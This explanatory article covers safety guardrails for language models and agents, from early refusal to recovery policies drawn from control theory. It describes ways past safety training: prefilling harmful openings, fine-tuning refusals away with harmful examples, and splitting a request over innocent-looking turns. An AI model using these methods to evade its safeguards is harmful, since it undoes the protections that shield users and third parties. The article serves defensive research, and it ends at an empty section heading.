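# Early refusal and mid-generation recovery as strategies for safe language model output

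## Where a safety measure can act in a generation

A large language model can produce harmful text, such as instructions for making a poison. An agent, a program that lets such a model act through software, can do harm directly, for instance by sending a confidential file to a stranger. Developers have two broad strategies against these harms. Early refusal declines a request before any substantive output, either in the model's first words or through a filter on the prompt. Recovery detects danger after output or action has begun and steers back to a safe course that is still useful where possible. According to *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), most guardrails, the safety checks around a deployed model, rely on refusal. Recovery draws heavily on robotics, where a machine already in motion can seldom simply stop.

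### Tokens, prefixes and tool calls

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. That token then joins the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The part of the answer generated so far is the prefix. If $q$ is the user's request and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each token:

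$$\Pr(y_1 y_2\cdots y_n\mid q)=\Pr(y_1\mid q)\cdot\Pr(y_2\mid q,\,y_1)\cdots\Pr(y_n\mid q,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{n-1}).$$

In autoregressive generation, a model chooses one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the request and on all the tokens already chosen. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this method the dominant paradigm and notes that it makes earlier choices hard to revisit.

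*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that an early mistake can spread through the rest of the text because each chosen token feeds all the later ones. Similarly, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) observe that a model with a partly unsafe answer in its prefix tends to go on producing unsafe text, and that attackers exploit this to get past safety training. They train the model to emit a special token that discards what it has written, after which it starts again. Whether a token is permanent therefore depends on the generation method, which designers can change. Tokens are already less permanent in diffusion text models, which fill in many masked positions at once and, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains, can mask an earlier token again and revise it.

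An agent adds tools to this process. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The developer's program sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and its arguments, the program runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation. The loop repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool. The model "never runs anything on its own", so a tool call is only text until other software executes it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of the decisions that the program around the model (the harness) makes, states as a rule that the model's reply is "a request, not a decision". A safety check can therefore act after the model requests a tool and before the program runs it.

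### Two cases

A user writing a safety leaflet might ask a chat assistant which household cleaning products people should never mix, and why. Nearly all of a good answer is harmless and useful. But an explanation of why a mixture is dangerous can go on to give quantities, containers and conditions, and with enough of that detail it becomes a recipe for toxic gas. The request doesn't determine whether the answer will go that far.

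Suppose a company tells an agent to send an incident report to an outside auditor. The agent must scan the report for personal data and check that the auditor is authorized to receive it before uploading it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, sorts tools into three kinds. Lookup tools only read, as when the agent opens the report. Verify tools run a check, such as the scan or the authorization check. Commit tools change the state of the world, as the upload does. The instruction itself is harmless, and if page 40 holds a patient's name, the agent learns of it only by scanning.

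*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that is safe to carry out and another that contains a single reason not to. In 166 pairs, the reason is visible in the instruction or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent can discover it only by using the tools, so no filter on the prompt could find it. This proportion reflects how Liu and colleagues built the test and is weak evidence of how often such cases arise in ordinary work, although problems that appear only during a task are common in offices.

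### When to check, and what to do on an alarm

The monitor is the component that judges whether an output or a proposed action is, or will lead to, a violation. Before generation, it has only the request. During generation, it also has the output so far, and afterwards it has the whole answer or tool call. Ready-made versions of all these checks are available to developers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on inputs, final outputs and individual tool calls. It also warns that the input check runs only for the first agent in a chain and the output check only for the agent that produces the final output, and it recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. For the auditor's report, that means checking the upload call.

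What the system does when the monitor fires is a separate decision. It can stop, rewrite the output, substitute a different answer or action, hand the task to another model or a person, or undo what has already happened. The two decisions together form a grid.

| Response to an alarm | Check before generation | Check during generation | Check after generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Early refusal | Late refusal: the answer breaks off | The finished answer or tool call goes no further |
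| Rewrite | Narrow the request to its safe part | Recovery: discard some text and continue safely | Recovery: redact the answer or correct the call |
| Substitute | Give a prepared safe answer | Recovery: switch to a safe continuation | Recovery: run a safe action in place of the proposed one |
| Hand over | Send the request to a weaker model or a person | Recovery: another model continues | Recovery: a person decides whether the action runs |
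| Undo | Nothing to undo | Withdraw text already shown | Recovery: restore or offset the effects of an action |

Early refusal occupies one cell of the grid. It includes cases where the model itself declines in its first few words. Generation has technically begun in these cases, but the model has not yet produced anything of substance. Late refusal stops an answer partway without supplying a safe continuation. In its extreme form, it withholds a finished answer, which looks to the user like an early refusal with a longer wait. Recovery occupies most of the lower right of the grid, and the rule or trained model that chooses the safe course there is called the recovery policy.

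The two decisions are separate, though people often conflate them. A system that checks continuously does not have to recover. If it cuts off the leaflet mid-sentence, the result is still a late refusal, however good the monitor is. Pandya and colleagues criticize existing guardrails because they typically only detect a problem and leave open what to do next.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a safety classifier (a smaller model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed) in the company's developer interface can refuse before any output or partway through, and the developer should then discard any partial text. If the developer has named a fallback model, what happens next depends on whether the text is streamed to the user as the model writes it. If it is, the fallback model continues from the partial answer. Otherwise, the system drops the partial answer and the fallback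 model starts again. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text without the code that marks a classifier's refusal, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, so a developer who counts only the codes will undercount refusals.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping does no harm if nothing has happened yet, most clearly when no user has seen the chat answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends holding the whole output until every check has finished where assurance matters most, even though the user waits longer. With streaming, offending content may appear briefly before the check catches it. Cutting off the output can also cause harm, for example if the leaflet describes a dangerous mixture but breaks off before advising the reader to open a window and leave the room. Stopping partway through an action in the physical world can do much more harm.

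Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI system steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed. If a guardrail only blocks the next steering command, the car still hits the obstacle, so their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces the command with a safe one. This works only while a safe action still exists, a condition that safe sets describe.

Stopping partway can also cause problems in software. A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a database in several steps, for example by creating a new table, copying records into it and deleting the old one. In the widely used database MySQL, statements that create, alter or delete tables generally cannot be rolled back, according to MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*. A failure at a later step therefore leaves the earlier changes in place. The documentation of Django, a framework for building websites, tells developers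 that they will have to undo the changes by hand after a failed migration on MySQL. An agent that stops halfway through a migration for safety reasons leaves the database in the same partly changed state, possibly while a live service is using it.

Stopping before the auditor's report is uploaded causes only a delay, but a refusal after the upload accomplishes nothing because the auditor already has the file. Liu and colleagues found agents stopping too late in this way, which they call post-hoc abstention. For example, an agent cancels a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, so the traveller has no flight by the time the agent reports the problem.

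Stopping an agent safely requires more than good timing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts an interruption as safe only if the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels its queued operations, keeps a checkpoint, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. Joshi describes a failure these requirements should catch, in which the harness discards a reply but a command the reply started keeps running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, as well as halting it.

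### Four criteria

Safety measures can easily make a system less helpful. For chat, the usual measure of helpfulness is the over-refusal rate, the share of safely answerable requests that the system declines or cuts short. For agents, it is task success. Safety and helpfulness scores are each easy to game alone, because a system can avoid all harm by refusing everything and avoid over-refusal by refusing nothing. *AgentAbstain* prevents this by pairing safe and unsafe versions of a task and giving credit only when the agent acts on the safe one and holds back on the other. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random cannot beat 25%. The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, though stronger models have appeared since.

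Delay has two parts: the time to the first useful token, and throughput, the rate at which text arrives after that. A check that must finish before the model starts adds to the first. A check during generation threatens the second, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures the threat with a ratio,

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\bar g},$$

where $r$ is the time the guardrail needs for a decision and $\bar g$ is the model's average time per token. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the guardrail takes 5, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the verdict arrives before the next token is due. Above 1, the user receives text at roughly the guardrail's pace. Handing over costs time as well: when a classifier declines before any output, the wait for the fallback model's first words includes the declined attempt.

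Exploitability is how easily an attacker can break the system. The attack success rate measures it as the share of adversarial attempts that end in a harmful output or action. This rate means little unless we also know how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

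Verifiability concerns what anyone can prove about the system, or at least bound. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always determines correctly whether a text violates it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but idealized policies about what a text would cause a reader to do are not, so every computable guard for them errs on infinitely many texts. The theorem doesn't set a minimum average error, so a guard may still be very good in ordinary use. For undecidable policies, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary.

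For agents, a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can enforce some rules exactly. For example, it can block an upload unless the scan for personal data and the authorization check have both succeeded, because a program can verify this from the log. But the log can't show whether the scan found all the personal data.

### False alarms, misses and thresholds

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the designer picks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (unsafe content that passes) but increases false alarms (alarms on safe content), so reducing both requires a better monitor.

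Checking early makes it harder to avoid both false alarms and missed harm, because the monitor has less text to judge. According to *FreoStream* (2026), a streaming monitor has no access to future tokens, so it stops harmless text that sounds alarming and passes text whose harm has yet to emerge. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences instead of judging each token, and catches 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. Because unsafe answers are rare in ordinary traffic, false alarms would still far outnumber catches at those rates. If 100 in 100,000 answers were unsafe, the monitor would catch about 90 of them early and raise about 7,400 false alarms, roughly 80 for every real catch.

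The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens when the alarm is triggered. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and accepted many false alarms because it thought a missed risky question could be catastrophic. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so most users still got an answer, though a somewhat worse one. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier to separate harmless from risky questions more finely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these handovers in testing, but that figure does not measure how many risky questions the classifier missed.

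The underlying calculation is simple. Let $p$ be the probability that the content is unsafe, $C_m$ the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. If an alarm reliably prevents the harm, it is worth raising when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A recovery policy that preserves most of a good answer lowers $C_f$, so the designer can use a more sensitive monitor than if every alarm ended the conversation. But the formula assumes that the response to an alarm works. If the recovery policy sometimes produces harmful output, an alarm improves safety less than the formula predicts, and the case for stopping instead is stronger where stopping is safe.

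## Working out which states can still be made safe

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe course still exists when it sounds. Control engineers developed a theory of when such a course exists for aircraft, cars and robots. The theory describes a system by its state, meaning everything about it that affects its future. For a car heading toward an obstacle, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

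### The safety value function

The designer first defines the failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A margin function $\ell(s)$ measures how far a state $s$ is from failure. It is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside. For the car, the margin can be the distance to the obstacle.

A state with a positive margin can still be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states that break no rule, because it contains only those from which some course of action avoids failure from then on.

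The safety value function gives each state a number, the worst margin that the system will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from now on:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. A state is in the safe set exactly when $V(s)\ge 0$.

To compute $V$, engineers use a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to the state $f(s,a)$, then

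$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come, and the choice of action affects only the latter. Because the equation takes a minimum, later successes can't make up for a bad moment, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and the Bellman equation adds them up. A computer can solve the equation by setting $V=\ell$ everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more step of the future, and the values of the lost states turn negative layer by layer, working backward from the failure set.

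Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2\cdot 5)=40$ metres to stop. Full braking is the best it can do, so at this speed $V$ is the distance to the obstacle minus 40 metres.

| Distance at 20 m/s | Rule broken yet? | $V$ | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | No | 10 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 40 m | No | 0 m | Stops at the obstacle |
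| 35 m | No | −5 m | Hits it at 7 m/s |
| 2 m | No | −38 m | Hits it at 19.5 m/s |

At 50 metres the car has 10 metres to spare, which it covers in half a second. At 35 metres it can no longer avoid a collision, although it will not hit the obstacle for at least another 1.75 seconds. A monitor that looks one step of 0.1 seconds ahead and raises an alarm if the next state is a collision will not fire until the obstacle is 2 metres away, 1.9 seconds after the last moment at which braking would have worked. It would fire in time if it tested the sign of $V$ instead of $\ell$ at the next state, because $V$ also accounts for what happens after that state.

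Even in a lost state, some actions are better than others. Braking from 35 metres, for example, still removes most of the impact speed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a controller designed to return to the safe set may not choose the least damaging action when a collision is certain.

$V$ is hard to use directly because there are too many states. A table with 100 values each for distance and speed has 10,000 entries. A realistic model of one F-16 fighter has 16 variables, and a table with 100 values for each would have $10^{32}$ entries. The methods below all avoid this computation, either by accepting a smaller safe set or by using a simpler model of the world.

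### Simplex and control barrier functions

A safety filter combines a monitor, a recovery policy and a rule for switching between the normal policy and the recovery policy. In the Simplex architecture, the normal controller can be a neural network or anything else that nobody can verify. Engineers verify only the monitor, the switch and a simple recovery policy, which this literature calls the backup controller. Let $S$ be a set of safe states that the recovery policy $\pi_b$ never leaves once inside. If the normal controller proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter carries out

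$$a_{\text{actual}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } f(s,a)\in S,\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that starts in $S$ never leaves it, whatever the normal controller proposes. If the filter passes the proposed action, the next state is in $S$ because the monitor has just checked it. If the filter blocks the action, the recovery policy runs from a state in $S$ and so stays in $S$. Changing the normal controller therefore doesn't require a new proof.

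The F-16 carries such a filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and starts that manoeuvre when the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

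Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To define a needless pull-up, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic pull-up is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

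A filter that hands control back as soon as the danger passes can switch rapidly between the two controllers. Some designs therefore keep the recovery policy in control until a release condition is met, such as a clear flight path or a person's approval.

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. The designer finds a function $h$ that is zero or positive exactly on a safe set, and allows only actions that satisfy

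$$\dot h(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(h(s)\bigr)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one nearest to what the normal controller proposed.

For the car, $h$ can be $V$ and $\alpha(h)$ can be $2h$ per second. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ is 10 metres and may fall by at most 20 metres per second, so the car can hold its speed but not accelerate. At 45 metres and the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A Simplex filter would not intervene until about 40 metres, and would then brake as hard as possible. The barrier gives a smoother ride but intervenes earlier. Finding $h$ is the hard part, because every state in the safe set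 must have an available action that satisfies the inequality.

### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a simplified model of the environment and rules about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A program learns to run the tank cheaply by opening and closing an inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds.

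The engineers first write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, which record just enough of the past to detect a violation. For the valve, the state records how long ago the setting last changed.

They also need an abstraction, a coarse finite model of the environment. In the model of the tank, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The model omits how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which the engineers don't know and the program has to learn. It must still allow everything the real tank can do.

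Combining the automaton with the abstraction yields a safety game between the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

Solving the game means finding its winning region, the states from which the controller can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to stay among the remaining states, until no such state is left. The winning region is the safe set for a worst-case environment. In the tank's winning region, the controller never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because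 three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, and stopping at 94 would be too late.

A preemptive shield gives the program a list of the safe actions before it chooses, so the program must be able to choose from a changing list. A post-posed shield acts after the choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It works with a finished program that has no information about the shield. If the program submits a ranking of actions, the shield can run the highest-ranked safe one.

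If a post-posed shield silently replaces a program's unsafe choices and the program receives the reward for the replacements, it never learns to avoid the unsafe ones. Penalizing those choices helps but doesn't guarantee that the program will avoid them, so the shield must stay on after training. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the unshielded program was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds, but its model of the world included only which side of the car was close to a wall.

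### Checking a plan while the system runs

Backup-based filters check each proposed action by simulating it, followed by the recovery policy, so they don't need a precomputed map of the safe set. They allow the action if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states where the system can safely remain forever. For the car, this final set consists of the states where it has stopped short of the obstacle. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its final set may be a holding circle, and a spacecraft's may be a safe orbit.

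*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this test is often overcautious, because it judges whether the recovery manoeuvre would succeed when the normal policy might be safe without it. Suppose the driver plans to steer around the obstacle, and the recovery policy is to brake in a straight line. One filter, model predictive shielding, tests the driver's plan for one short interval followed by braking. At 40 metres the test fails and the filter brakes, even though the driver's plan was safe. Another filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the normal policy can run before a safe switch to the recovery policy. It finds that the car can steer past the obstacle and brake on the clear road beyond, so it doesn't intervene. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the normal policy alone wherever model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper's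 result depends on how far ahead it searches.

The recovery policy does not have to be trustworthy if something else checks its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that stores a plan it has already checked. At each step, the normal controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan that should end safely. A checking module then simulates the new plan. If the plan passes, the system stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan. As long as the checker is correct and the first stored plan is safe, the system stays safe whatever either controller proposes.

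Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying toward each other across a circle, with a neural-network collision-avoidance system as the backup controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the checker and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them pass at 1,600 feet and so fly straighter routes. The checker improved on the networks alone in both cases, but it had an accurate simulator of the aircraft.

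### What the guarantees assume

Each method proves safety for a model of the world, and needs different things from the designer.

| Method | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|
| Safety value function | A model of how actions change the state, and enough computation to cover every state |
| Simplex | A verified recovery policy and a set of states that it never leaves |
| Control barrier function | A function $h$ for which some available action always satisfies the inequality |
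| Shield | Complete rules, and an abstraction that allows everything the real environment can do |
| Backup-based filter | A recovery policy, a final set where it can remain, and a simulator that is accurate for the whole manoeuvre |
| Black-box Simplex | A correct checker and a safe plan at the start |

All of them also assume that the system starts in a safe state and that the monitor measures the state correctly. Small errors in the model can matter a great deal. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 40 to 50 metres, so at 50 metres it must brake immediately instead of having half a second to spare. Engineers can plan for this by assuming the worst braking within some range, but the system will then intervene earlier.

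Recovery can itself cause harm if it is based on a wrong reading of the state. If an F-16's navigation unit failed and gave the collision-avoidance system the wrong orientation, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its inputs and doesn't start a recovery when a part it relies on has failed.

### The state, failure and brakes of a language model

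Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue for applying such filters to conversations too. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Put it in a bowl" is harmless as a sentence, but the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl". Checking each sentence for harmful content would miss the danger, just as the one-step monitor missed the obstacle.

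They treat the conversation as a game. The chatbot tries to keep the margin positive while an imagined opponent chooses the user's most harmful plausible behaviour. The value function becomes

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\text{user}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z_t),$$

where $z$ is the model's internal representation of the conversation and of the user's situation. They state a theorem like the one for Simplex. If the monitor correctly predicts whether the recovery policy will succeed, and the conversation starts in a state that passes the monitor's test, then no plausible user behaviour leads to failure, whatever the chatbot would otherwise have written.

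This argument depends on which user behaviour counts as "plausible". If the designer counts everything a user could conceivably do, hardly any useful answer is safe, because someone could misuse even the leaflet on cleaning products. If the designer counts only normal behaviour, the theorem gives no protection against attackers. Nobody can measure the limits of what users do in the way a car's designer can measure its brakes.

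The theorem also covers only failures that the model detects. A chatbot can't observe whether a user is injured or in distress, so the failure set contains the states in which the model itself infers that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac show GPT-4, an older model, warning that a bowl in a transcript might not be microwave-safe, but they call this anecdotal. They built no working filter, and they expect statistical assurances rather than hard guarantees for the foreseeable future.

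Text is easier than driving in one respect, because the state of an answer is the request plus the prefix, and adding a token changes it in a perfectly predictable way. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so no computer can tabulate their values. The larger difficulty is defining failure, which depends on what a reader does with the text. Researchers have still applied barrier functions and shields to language models, but the guarantees depend on how they define failure.

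For a language model, the equivalent of braking is withholding the answer. Discarding text the user hasn't seen is usually harmless, so nearly every state of an unseen answer is in the safe set, however dangerous the draft has become. A monitor can therefore check the finished draft once instead of predicting how it will turn out, although waiting that long would be disastrous in a car. The exceptions are urgent questions, such as one from a user who has just mixed two cleaning products, because delaying or withholding the answer could cause harm.

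Streaming removes this advantage because the system can't take back text that a user has read. The state now includes what the user knows. Suppose a recipe for toxic gas has five essential details, and a reader who has four can guess the last. Once the fourth appears on the screen, it is too late to stop, even though the recipe is incomplete. A system can regain some time to stop by delaying the display of text. If the monitor needs 30 tokens to recognize a dangerous passage, holding back the latest 30 lets the system discard the passage before anyone reads it.

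Agents often have no safe way to stop. An agent halfway through a database migration, for example, needs a plan for finishing or reversing the work. In the auditor example, the agent can stop safely at any point before the upload, but uploading a file that the auditor has no right to see puts the agent in a lost state.

Black-box Simplex suggests a remedy for agents. Before each action that changes something, the agent would need a checked plan for ending safely from the state that the action will produce. An agent that wants to delete an old table would first have to copy it and confirm that the copy can be restored, which keeps the state after the deletion inside the safe set. Checking such a plan requires reliably predicting how databases, websites and people will respond, and engineers have no simulator for an office comparable to the one for the F-16. Recovery RL (a robotics method)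 and Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard therefore learn from experience which states are likely to end in failure, but they do not prove that a state is safe.

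## Building refusal at the start of an answer

A chat system can almost always decline safely before its language model writes the first token. Early refusal declines at this point, either by filtering the prompt or by training the model to begin its answer with a refusal.

### What the filter and the model can see

A prompt filter is a separate classifier that reads the request and passes it on or returns a refusal. Developers can retrain it or change its threshold without changing the main model. A trained refusal comes from the main model itself, which computes probabilities for its first token as usual. Safety training has raised the probability of openings such as "I cannot" after requests that look harmful.

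Both base the decision on the text before the answer, and that text may not show whether the answer will become harmful, as with the leaflet on cleaning products.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activations in harmful and harmless conversations. The two sets of activations overlapped directly after the prompt but separated as the answer grew, provided the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activations there. A simple classifier trained on those readings, taken every 25 tokens, was more than 99.5% accurate. A check on the prompt alone therefore has the least information for telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

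Attackers can make the prompt even less informative by spreading a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. According to *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), input filters offer little protection against this.

Early refusal takes little compute. A filter that blocks a request avoids generating an answer at all, and a trained refusal is usually only a few sentences long, although one that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to a question about burglary ran to 325 tokens. The user has read nothing harmful, so nothing needs retracting. The decision is also easy to log, because there is one per request and it comes at a known point. A filter's verdict is already a data field, while refusals that the model writes itself are harder to count, though simple text patterns find most of them. When Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored answers this way in *Mind the GAP*, the patterns agreed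 with a language model judge in 97.1% of the cases they compared. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the patterns had missed a safe answer.

### Refusals that depended on a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) how much trained refusals relied on their opening words. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

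The next experiment used base models, which have had no safety training, and fixed the first words of their answers. Without a fixed opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when the answer began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers.

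To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model (the version after safety training) with its base model, one position at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\Pr\nolimits_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid q,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\Pr_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid q,y_{<t})}{\Pr_{\text{base}}(v\mid q,y_{<t})}.$$

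Here $q$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, "I" and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.48. If both models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at some later position, the divergence is zero, which means safety training has not changed the next-token probabilities there.

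Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

If alignment is shallow, a model should continue a harmful answer that is already under way. The researchers tested this by prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the aligned model continue. The share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% after 5 supplied tokens and 57.0% after 40. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answers, and Anthropic's developer interface also allowed prefilling at the time.

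Shallow refusals are also easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The largest changes were again in the first tokens. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can defend against this by penalizing changes to the first five tokens' probabilities. With that penalty, full training on the harmful examples produced a rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and scores on two of three ordinary tasks dropped by less than two points. Applying the strong penalty at every position also kept the model safe but lowered the scores on all three tasks. The largest drop was in school mathematics, where the model solved 2.1% of the problems after training, compared with 41.7% without a penalty.

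### Why ordinary training stops so early

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ can be split after its first token:

$$\Pr(h\mid q)=\Pr(h_1\mid q)\cdot\Pr(h_{>1}\mid q,h_1).$$

If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the probability of the whole answer is zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token is 1. The model then never starts the harmful answer by itself, but would always finish it if something else supplied the first token.

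Ordinary training seldom affects the second factor because it lacks suitable examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and people don't write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded for its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

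Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's score before conversion to a probability is $p-1$. If the base model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95. If it then gives each of the next words 0.99, because they follow naturally, the gradient has size 0.01 and training hardly changes the model there. Lyu and colleagues prove that the contributions of these later words become negligible as the base model's confidence in them approaches 1.

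Real models assign lower probabilities to the next token than the theorem assumes. In base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the training signal is still substantial, at roughly half its initial size, so the lack of examples of refusing after a harmful opening probably matters more. Every later token in a normal refusal follows the start of a refusal, so even a strong signal there would teach the model to finish refusals, but not what to do after a harmful opening.

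### Training on answers that begin badly

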